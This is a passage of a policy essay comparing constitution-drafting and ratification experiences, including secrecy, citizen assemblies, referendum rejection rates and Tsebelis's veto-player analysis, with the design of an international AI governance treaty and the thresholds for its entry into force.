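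Across the two experiments, taking part had little effect on support for the constitution. Signs that the process was fair increased support, regardless of how much influence the public actually had. The respondents had nothing at stake, and nobody was campaigning against the text, so the effect could be weaker in a real dispute. Results from surveys of real processes are mixed. In Uganda, people who took part did not regard the constitution as more legitimate than others did. In Tunisia, participants were more supportive than others, perhaps because supporters were keener to take part.

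### For and against closed doors

Elster argues that secrecy lets delegates change their minds because they have no audience. The votes of Gerry and Strong in Philadelphia support this, as does the case of a Chilean delegate who liked some of the right's proposals but did not dare vote for them. Elkins and colleagues write that drafters in open talks feel they must signal loyalty to the people they represent, which can push them towards more extreme positions. They also cite research showing that sessions of the US Congress grew longer once they were televised.

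Defenders of openness reply that drafters can use privacy to serve their own interests. In the Seychelles in 1992, a commission dominated by President Albert René's party met behind closed doors. Its draft would have allocated more than a third of the seats in parliament according to the parties' shares of the presidential vote, which critics said would guarantee the president a majority. More than 40% of voters rejected the draft, enough to defeat it. The commission then met on live television and took proposals from interest groups. Its next draft dropped the formula, and in June 1993 more than 70% of voters approved it.

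The Seychelles case shows that voters in a referendum can block self-dealing that closed talks allowed. It is weaker evidence that televised drafting helps, because the main opposition party also joined the second round and both parties then campaigned for the text. Self-dealing is also not inevitable. Elkins and colleagues say their preliminary evidence decidedly does not support the suspicion, held by Elster and others, that parliaments enlarge their own powers when they write constitutions.

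Drafters decide separately who may watch and who may take part, though people often treat these as one choice. Chile's 24 experts bargained in private with every major party represented, while South Africa's two largest parties left out Inkatha, which later boycotted the assembly. Elster's argument justifies excluding an audience, but not an opponent whose consent the drafters will need.

### An open start, private bargaining and an open finish

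Elster's hourglass model, which puts private bargaining between two rounds of public debate, is meant to combine the benefits of secrecy and participation. South Africa's successful process came close to this model, but so did the process for the European constitution, which failed. The Philadelphia Convention succeeded without an initial public debate, and the Lisbon Treaty was ratified with little public involvement at any stage outside Ireland.

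So the hourglass is neither necessary nor sufficient for a lasting text. Where private bargaining did produce one, the bargainers could usually win the support of the people who had to approve it. Ramaphosa and Meyer negotiated for disciplined parties whose members then voted in the assembly. In France, most Socialist sympathisers voted against the European constitution even though the party officially supported it. Chile's experts agreed among themselves but had no control over the council that rewrote their draft.

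This explanation comes from the same few cases and could be wrong, but it fits Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer's argument that a bargain lasts as long as its parties remain strong enough to defend it. It also suggests that the open stages serve different purposes from the closed one. At the start, drafters can find out what people will not accept, and at the end they have to persuade them.

### Citizens chosen by lot

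In *Lessons From Chile*, Gardels, the editor of the magazine *Noema*, blames the failure of Chile's constitutional drafts on the elections that filled its two drafting bodies. Campaigns for seats brought in money, media attention and feelings about the government of the day, and each time the winners wrote for their own side. He would instead choose drafters by lottery, have constitutional experts advise them, and put the result to a referendum.

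A lottery would have almost completely corrected the right's underrepresentation in Chile's constitutional convention. In November 2021 the right won about 44% of the seats in the Chamber of Deputies. If 44% of citizens leaned that way, a random draw of 155 people would include about 68 of them, and the chance of drawing fewer than 52, the number needed to block an article, is below 1%. The elected convention had 37 members from the right. The calculation assumes that people on the right would accept the invitation as often as everyone else, which organisers would need to check.

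People drawn by lot, though, don't represent any group that can campaign for their text or vote for it in parliament. This matters less in Chile, where a referendum could enact the draft directly, than in Iceland, where only parliament could. Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer noted in 2018 that no assembly chosen by lot or elected without parties had yet produced a whole new constitution that came into force. Ireland's assemblies, which Gardels offers as his model, dealt with single questions such as abortion.

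A contributor to *The Contours of Participatory Democracy in the 21st Century* warns that new citizen bodies can become "shortcuts", which give influence to the few who take part and none to the rest. On this view, an assembly should help other citizens judge and influence a decision, for example by publishing its evidence and reasons before a referendum. That would suit Chile better than having 155 people write the whole draft, and it would leave parties to negotiate the text.

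### What this means for AI talks

In treaty negotiations, governments act much as strong political parties do in constitution drafting. Their delegates work under instructions and can't adopt an outsider's suggestion without permission from home. If Hudson is right, public comments will barely change the wording of an AI treaty once negotiations begin.

Public input should therefore come earlier, while governments are still deciding their delegates' instructions, and it should focus on goals and prohibitions more than wording. In Iceland and Egypt, the public had the most influence on rights. People can say whether a machine should ever decide to launch a weapon, or whether they want a right to challenge an automated decision, but they are much less able to say whether a limit on training should be 10²³ or 10²⁴ FLOP. Publishing drafts is still worthwhile, because outsiders can find errors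 and loopholes that the drafters missed.

Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, proposes something similar for the UN dialogue and the AI summits. He asks their organisers to create "docking points", places in the official process where governments would hear and consider the results of public deliberations from around the world. He claims that participation builds legitimacy and cuts through geopolitical deadlock. Hirschl and Hudson's experiments give some support to the claim about legitimacy, provided people think the process is fair, but nothing in the constitutional research supports the claim about deadlock.

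A treaty needs cooperation from opposition parties as well as from the governments negotiating it, because in a democracy the opposition may be in power by the time the treaty comes up for ratification. The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the administration's opponents now decide whether to ratify it. An American treaty also needs the votes of 67 senators, more than either party normally has. A president who wanted an AI treaty to last would have good reason to include senior members of the other party in the talks, even if the talks were closed to the public.

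Some matters need confidentiality. Governments can't bargain if every possible concession appears in the news, and inspectors can't publish trade secrets or test results that show how to misuse a model. These reasons don't apply to the mandate, the list of participants or the exemptions in each draft. Publishing drafts without the states' positions, as the Council of Europe eventually did, lets outsiders criticise the text while delegates can still compromise. Releasing the positions after, say, ten years would let voters judge their governments, though it would make delegates slightly less frank.

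This evidence gives Landemore's plan mixed support. Her chatbot stage asks about aims and limits, which is where public input has worked best. But the AI companies that ran it could filter suggestions as strong parties do. Hirschl and Hudson's results make this more worrying, because a consultation that merely looked fair could win support for a text that participants had hardly influenced. The companies could reduce the risk by giving independent researchers the anonymized answers and by explaining which widely shared demands the draft left out. Her later stages, with national assemblies and then a global one, would depend less on the companies but would have Iceland's weakness. If the aim were a binding treaty, some governments would have to promise in advance to put the assembly's text to a vote at home or explain publicly why they would not.

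The US–China channel resembles the one between Ramaphosa and Meyer, and privacy suits its present tasks. An incident line or shared testing methods would bind only the two governments, so other countries lose little by being absent. But if Washington and Beijing settled a global charter between themselves and presented it as finished, other states could refuse to ratify it, and refusal by those with large data centres or chip factories could do real damage. Other states would need a chance to amend the text before it was final. The two governments should also publish whatever they agree in writing, since outsiders know of their November understanding on military decisions mainly from Bessent's remarks.

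## Scope and ratification rules compared

Whoever writes a global AI charter, other governments will eventually have to accept or refuse the whole text. Voters who face the same choice over a new constitution nearly always accept it, but the usual figure for refusals understates how often voters in democracies refuse. Chile's two refusals are therefore less unusual than that figure suggests.

### How often voters say no

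Elkins and Hudson's *The constitutional referendum in historical perspective* counts national votes on constitutional questions from 1789 to 2016. Voters rejected 11 of 179 new constitutions (6%) and 174 of 451 amendments (39%). Shortly before Chile's 2022 vote, Hudson wrote in Agora's *Chile’s constitutional referendum* that rejections were rare enough to make a referendum look "almost costless" to politicians. Chile then raised the number of rejected constitutions to 13 of 181, according to a New York Times report that Portside republished.

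Many of the approvals came from countries where the government could not lose the vote. Support for new constitutions averaged 84%, and many results were close to unanimous. For amendments, Elkins and Hudson found that a country one standard deviation more democratic than another was 40% less likely to approve a proposal. Their estimate for new constitutions was in the same direction but not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few rejections to analyse.

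The figures do not include a separate rejection rate for new constitutions in democracies. If half of the 179 votes were formalities, the 11 rejections came from about 90 real contests, a rate of 12%. If two thirds were formalities, the rate was 18%. These estimates are rough, because unelected rulers sometimes lose too. Uruguay's military government lost a referendum on its own constitution in 1980, then imposed some of the changes anyway.

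Gherghina and Qvortrup (2024), in *Compulsory voting, economic conditions and turnout*, counted 154 constitutional referendums in 57 democracies between 1980 and 2022, of which 44 (29%) failed. Most of the referendums were about amendments, and new constitutions were too rare to analyse separately. Approval was more likely where voting was voluntary and turnout was low. They suspect that people with little interest in politics are warier of change, which fits what happened in Chile when voting became compulsory.

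Leaders also avoid votes they might lose. Elkins and Hudson identified 68 new constitutions that replaced one whose amendments required a referendum, and only 34 went to the voters. Some processes fail earlier because the parties cannot agree on a text, and Zulueta-Fülscher (2023) counts these in *How Constitution-making Fails and What We Can Learn from It*. Voters can also refuse to let drafting begin, as Ecuador's did in November 2025 (Martínez-Moscoso 2025, *The People's Verdict*). The 6% includes none of these failures.

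### How objections add up

Objections to different clauses add up in a vote on a whole text, but how fast they do so depends on whether the same people object each time. Suppose a draft has three clauses, and 80 out of 100 voters support each one:

| Who objects | Voters with at least one objection | Result if every objector votes no |
|---|---|---|
| The same 20 people each time | 20 | Passes, 80 to 20 |
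| Objections unrelated to one another | 49 | Passes, 51 to 49 |
| A different 20 people each time | 60 | Fails, 40 to 60 |

If objections to different clauses are unrelated, adding a fourth clause with 80% support would defeat the draft by 59 to 41. But the objections also have to be strong enough that people vote against the whole draft over one clause. In the last row of the table, the draft passes if 11 of the 60 objectors vote for it despite the clause they dislike.

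Just after Chile's 2022 referendum, the polling firm Cadem asked people who had voted against the draft constitution for their main reason. In the results, reproduced in George Tsebelis's *Cases of Failed Amendments* (2025), 21% named the convention's conduct, 16% plurinationality and Indigenous autonomy, 11% limits on private property and on choice in services such as health and education, 6% value issues such as abortion, and 6% the changes to the political system. If everyone who put plurinationality first had voted yes instead, the No share would have fallen from 62% to 52%, and the draft would still have lost. If those who put property and choice first had also switched, it would have won with about 55%.

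Most of the draft's 388 articles played no part in this. Guiloff and Lovera (2025), in *The law and political economy of highly detailed constitutional regulations*, note that plurinationality dominated the debate, while the plan to abolish the Constitutional Court's advance review of bills hardly made the news. The few clauses that people feel strongly about therefore seem to endanger a long text more than its length does.

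Voters in referendums approve whole constitutions far more often than amendments, which suggests that broad texts are not always riskier. Elkins and Hudson suggest that few people form an opinion on a text of ten or twenty thousand words, and that people without an opinion tend to vote yes. A narrow change makes the risk easier to see. They advise leaders who want to win to present their changes as a new constitution. But part of the difference in approval rates must come from undemocratic votes, which are more common for new constitutions.

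In 1992 Canada's government put a package of constitutional changes to a referendum with a very general question. Two scholars whom Elkins and Hudson quote think the vague wording was meant to prevent "a coalition of negative minorities", each opposed to a different part. Voters still rejected the package. Some blame the defeat on the prime minister, Brian Mulroney, who was deeply unpopular by then. A long text is probably harder to defeat until someone organises a campaign against it.

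### What a package makes possible

Splitting a text into separate votes prevents groups from trading concessions. Imagine three equal-sized groups and three clauses. Each clause gives a different group five points and takes two points from each of the others. If the groups vote on the clauses separately, each clause loses by two groups to one. If they vote on all three together, each group gains five points, loses four and votes yes.

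The Philadelphia delegates traded concessions when they combined an equal Senate with the House's control of money bills. Such trades work best when the people who make them also ratify them, or can persuade those who do. In a referendum, opponents can remind each group of the clauses it dislikes, and nobody may be able to defend the bargain as a whole.

Splitting constitutional amendments into separate proposals may make them less likely to pass. Voters in the Marshall Islands approved a package of four amendments in 1990 but only one of 35 separate proposals in 1995, though the 1995 proposals may have been worse.

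Some countries have mixed the two methods. In 2012, Icelanders voted on their draft as a whole and separately on five disputed points. Brazil adopted its constitution in 1988 but left two divisive questions, whether to restore the monarchy and whether to keep a presidential system, for a referendum five years later, which kept them from holding up the rest.

### Ireland's single questions

Ireland can change its constitution only by referendum, and since 2012 its governments have often asked a citizens' assembly for advice first. The Constitutional Convention of 2012–14 had 66 citizens chosen by lot, 33 politicians and a chair. Later assemblies had 99 citizens and a chair. Governments then put single recommendations to the voters:

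| Proposal | Date | Yes | No | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow same-sex marriage | 22 May 2015 | 62.1% | 37.9% | 60.5% |
| Lower the minimum age for presidents from 35 to 21 | 22 May 2015 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 60.5% |
| Let parliament legalise abortion | 25 May 2018 | 66.4% | 33.6% | 64.1% |
| Recognise families not based on marriage | 8 March 2024 | 32.3% | 67.7% | 44.4% |
| Replace the clause on women's duties in the home with one on family care | 8 March 2024 | 26.1% | 73.9% | 44.4% |

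Keeping a proposal narrow did not guarantee that it would pass. The proposals to allow same-sex marriage and to lower the minimum age for presidents came from the same convention and went to voters on the same day, but the first passed easily and the second lost badly. The result was partly foreseeable from the convention's own votes, in which about 79% of members supported same-sex marriage but only about half supported the lower age.

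The 2018 abortion vote could have gone wrong because the amendment only gave parliament the power to make law. The government therefore published an outline of the law it intended to pass, which allowed abortion on request up to 12 weeks. Voters could then compare that plan with the existing ban. An assembly and then a parliamentary committee had also spent months examining the evidence in public.

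In 2024 the government gave voters much less detail. It proposed to protect families founded on marriage or "other durable relationships" but did not define the phrase, and opponents asked what it would mean for inheritance, tax and immigration. The assembly had wanted the state to take reasonable measures to support carers in the home and the wider community, but the government's text only committed the state to "strive" to support care within families.

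The care proposal therefore drew objections from opposite sides. Some disability campaigners and carers thought it promised too little, while conservatives wanted to keep the old wording on mothers. Objections can add up even within a single clause. Nearly all the parties in parliament supported both proposals, but they campaigned weakly. Gherghina and Qvortrup found that support from the main parties on both sides was associated with approval, but not strongly enough to rule out chance.

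Five votes in one country cannot show how much the assemblies contributed. Irish opinion on marriage and abortion had been changing for years, and a government might have won both votes without the assemblies. The 2024 defeats do show that a government loses much of the benefit of an assembly if it rewrites the recommendation.

### Tsebelis's method

How far a text can go also depends on whose consent it needs. Tsebelis models this in *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* by placing each actor at the policy it likes best and assuming that it prefers closer policies to more distant ones. The win-set is the set of proposals that the required actors would accept in place of the existing rule. The core is the set of existing rules that no proposal could get enough support to replace.

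If seven legislators hold positions 1 to 7 on a line and need five votes to change a rule, any rule from 3 to 5 will stay where it is. For example, legislators 4 to 7 would like to move a rule at 3 to the right, but they have only four votes, and only legislators 1 and 2 want to move it to the left. If a change needs six votes, every rule from 2 to 6 is stuck.

For any set of preferences, requiring one more actor's consent never makes the core smaller, and adding an alternative route to change never makes it larger.

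Chile's 1980 constitution had several routes for amendments. The positions here are invented, on a scale from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right), but the steps follow Tsebelis's analysis:

1. The ordinary route required three fifths of each chamber and the president. Suppose three fifths of the deputies would agree to move any rule outside the range 40–60, and three fifths of the senators any rule outside 50–70. The president is at 20. All three want to move a rule left only if it is above 70, and right only if it is below 20. Everything from 20 to 70 is stuck.
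2. Two thirds of each chamber could override the president. The higher majority widens the deputies' range to 35–65 and the senators' to 45–75. The president no longer counts, so everything from 35 to 75 is stuck.
3. A rule is safe only if both routes fail, which leaves 35 to 70.
4. A president whom Congress had overridden could call a plebiscite, and the voters could then side with the president. On paper this leaves nothing safe. Tsebelis thinks no elected president would try it, because it would mean open war with Congress, so he leaves it out of his comparison of countries.

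In this example, a conservative rule at 65 survives because too few senators want to change it, even though the president and three fifths of the deputies do. Similarly, major reforms without the right's support failed in 1992, 1994 and 1995, while those of 1989 and 2005 passed after long negotiations with it. Some chapters needed two thirds even on the ordinary route. In 2022 Congress lowered the requirement to four sevenths, or 89 votes in the 155-seat lower house. Before that, a reform needed 93 votes there, or 104 for those chapters.

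Tsebelis had predicted in print that President Bachelet's attempt to replace the constitution would fail, and it did. But he claims only that a small core makes change possible, without making it likely. His method also depends on knowing what the actors want, which may change during the talks.

### Why referendums surprised him

By this reasoning, referendums should make change easier. A simple majority of millions of voters has no core, so for any existing rule there should be a proposal that most people prefer. Tsebelis therefore had to explain why Chile's voters refused twice. He distinguishes three kinds of No voter:

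- Some prefer the existing constitution to the draft but would accept an improved draft.
- Some prefer the existing constitution even to an improved draft.
- Some prefer the draft to the existing constitution but vote no because they are comparing it with a better one they have in mind.

Voters who reject a draft in the hope of a better one are left with a constitution they like less if no better draft follows. Tsebelis would ask voters "Do you prefer this constitution to the current one?" to make the choice clear. He concedes that Chile may have had too few of these voters to decide the result. He also suggests that both drafts may have been further from the typical voter's views than the amended 1980 constitution was, which fits the evidence better.

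A new question might also fail to help if voters have good reason to expect another draft. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) notes that President Boric said before the vote that he was open to discussing an alternative if the draft lost. This encouraged people who disliked both the old constitution and the draft to vote no.

Michel (2016) adds a reason why drafters misjudge voters. In his model, the prospect of a referendum makes drafters write something citizens will accept, but this effect fails when uncertainty is high, which is when a country most needs it.

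### Who could block, and what was the fallback

| Text | Who could block ratification | Fallback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US constitution, 1787 | Any five of 13 states | The Articles at first, later life outside the new union | In force |
| South Africa, 1996 | A third of the assembly, unless 60% of voters overruled it; the Constitutional Court | An interim constitution and the risk of more violence | In force |
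| European constitution, 2004 | Any one of 25 states | The existing treaties | Abandoned |
| Iceland, 2012 | A majority in either of two successive parliaments | The 1944 constitution | Never enacted |
| Chile, 2022 and 2023 | Half of the voters | The amended 1980 constitution | Rejected twice |
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | Any one of 44 named states | Voluntary halts to testing | Not in force |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | States with over a third of consumption | No limits, but less trade with parties | In force |
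| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | No small group | Each state's own laws | Not yet in force |

For the three texts in force, the alternative to adoption was unpleasant or became so. In the other cases, the people who could block the text found the existing rules tolerable.

The AI convention is evidence that a low threshold is not enough. Almost nobody can block it, but it is still not in force, since a state loses little by waiting. These judgments are weakened, though, by how easy it is to call a fallback tolerable after people have chosen it. Chile's party leaders did not find theirs tolerable in November 2019.

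For treaties that need every member's consent, Koenig and Finke (2007) use a version of the core that they call the unanimity core, the set of arrangements that nobody can change without making at least one state worse off. When the EU grew from 15 states to 25, its members' preferences became less alike, which made them less likely to agree on a change.

The same reasoning applies to a limit on AI. Suppose 0 means no limit, 10 means a complete halt, and three governments must all ratify. Government A wants a limit of 2, B wants 5 and C wants 8. Each accepts any limit closer to its ideal than 0, the outcome without an agreement. A therefore accepts anything below 4, B anything below 10 and C any limit at all. The treaty's limit must be below 4, even though B and C want a higher one. If a fourth government with an ideal of 0.5 also had to ratify, the limit would have to be below 1.

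The ceiling rises if having no agreement becomes a worse outcome. If a serious accident convinced all three that it was as bad as a score of −3, A would accept anything below 7. Governments might also offer A concessions on another subject, such as chips or money, in return for a stricter limit.

### A short charter or a full one

A full AI charter would cover testing, military uses, access for poorer countries, public information and other issues in one text, which would allow large trades between states. Poorer states could accept limits in return for computing power, and the leading states could accept inspections in return for wide participation.

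Each subject added to a charter gives governments another reason to refuse it. Suppose each clause has a 5% chance of being unacceptable to a given government, independently of the others, and no concession elsewhere can make up for it. The government then has an 86% chance of accepting a three-clause charter and a 60% chance of accepting a ten-clause one. If both the United States and China must accept the charter, the chances fall to 74% and 36%.

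The alternative is a short charter with a few general duties, followed by protocols that states can join separately. The ozone treaties worked this way, and limits on ozone-depleting chemicals came only two and a half years after the framework. But the protocols might never be written. Governments could claim credit for joining the charter and stop there, as the signatories of the Council of Europe's convention may do now that its scope is so narrow. Separate protocols also make it harder to trade benefits for obligations, since a government that wants computing power could join the protocol that provides it and ignore the one on inspections.

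It would therefore make sense to put promises that depend on each other in the same text and leave the rest for later. For example, a first protocol could combine sharing test results between governments, inspections and a fund for countries without data centres. A list this short would limit objections, though negotiators would still disagree about what belongs on it.

A treaty's level of detail matters as well as the number of subjects it covers. Guiloff and Lovera argue that the drafters of Chile's second constitution wrote detailed clauses for the courts to enforce, to protect their economic model from later elected majorities. They are critics of that model, but their point applies to any AI treaty. A numerical threshold in the main text ties future governments to today's guess about which systems are dangerous. A vaguer duty is easier to keep up to date but also easier to evade.

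### Counting frontier computing

The ozone rule, which counted shares of consumption, suggests a similar rule for AI based on shares of the computing power that can train the most advanced models. Suppose the United States has 70%, China 15% and everyone else 15%. These numbers are invented, but the problem they show would be real:

| Share needed for entry into force | Can it start without China? | Can it start without the United States? |
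|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | Yes | No |
| 80% | Yes | No |
| 90% | No | No |

With a threshold of two thirds, the treaty could take effect without China, but the US Senate would be unlikely to ratify a treaty that did not bind China. With a threshold of 90%, the US and China would each have a veto, as if the treaty required both by name. This is less risky than the test ban treaty's list of 44 required ratifiers, because only two governments could block it. But one election or a quarrel over Taiwan could still keep the treaty from taking effect.

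States would also have to agree on what to count. Chinese firms rent American-designed chips in data centres in other countries, so a share could belong to the country where the chips are, the company that owns them or the company that uses them. Governments might hide capacity to avoid limits or exaggerate it to gain influence. The ozone negotiators used figures from a past year, 1986, which nobody could change. Past figures for AI would soon be out of date, since a country could build a lot of capacity while others were ratifying.

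One safeguard is a clause that lets ratifying states meet after, say, two years and decide to bring the treaty into force without the rest. The United States proposed something like this for the nuclear test ban. Such a clause could produce a treaty that binds only cautious states.

Countries also have their own rules for approving agreements. In the United States, a treaty needs 67 Senate votes, but Congress can also approve some international agreements by simple majorities in both houses, and presidents make others alone. In Tsebelis's terms, these extra routes can only make agreement easier, but they also make it easier to leave. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026.

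### Changing the fallback

Without an agreement, each government keeps its own laws and hopes that its companies stay ahead or catch up. The leading states may prefer this to inspections, at least until something goes badly wrong. Treaty drafters can make refusal less attractive by setting a fixed starting date, sharing safety research only with members, or restricting sales of advanced chips to non-members.

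Threats to cut off chips may have little effect on China, the state whose participation matters most. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so China would lose less by staying out than a country that can still buy them. Offering to ease those restrictions would be a stronger incentive, but American officials see them as part of their country's lead. Pressure on smaller states could work better but still leave China out.

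Governments that refuse a treaty may say they are waiting for a better one. A legislature voting on a charter should therefore ask its government what will happen after a refusal, and when.

### Limits that change without new ratification

A fixed limit on training computation would soon become too loose if the amount needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year. A charter could adopt the Montreal Protocol's rule, which lets two thirds of the parties tighten existing limits for all parties. Other treaties treat silence as consent. Under the MARPOL convention on pollution from ships, a change to the technical rules can take effect unless a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's shipping tonnage, object within a set period. A party that objects is not bound by the change.

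Either method could keep an AI limit current, but each has its own risks:

- **Refusal at the start.** A government that expects to lose later votes may decline to ratify at all. Senators may also object to giving other countries power over limits on American companies.
- **Departure.** A state that loses an important vote can withdraw. Under the ozone treaty the stakes were refrigerators and spray cans, and countries had less reason to leave than they might over a technology they consider vital to their security.
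- **Delay.** Ozone adjustments normally take effect six months after notice. At a threefold yearly improvement, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by more than 40% in that time.
- **Loosening.** A majority under pressure from its companies could raise the limits, and the dissenters would have no veto.

Drafters could guard against loosening by letting two thirds of the parties tighten a limit but requiring consensus to relax it. Governments that already thought the limits too strict would then have more reason to stay out, because they could not count on getting them relaxed.
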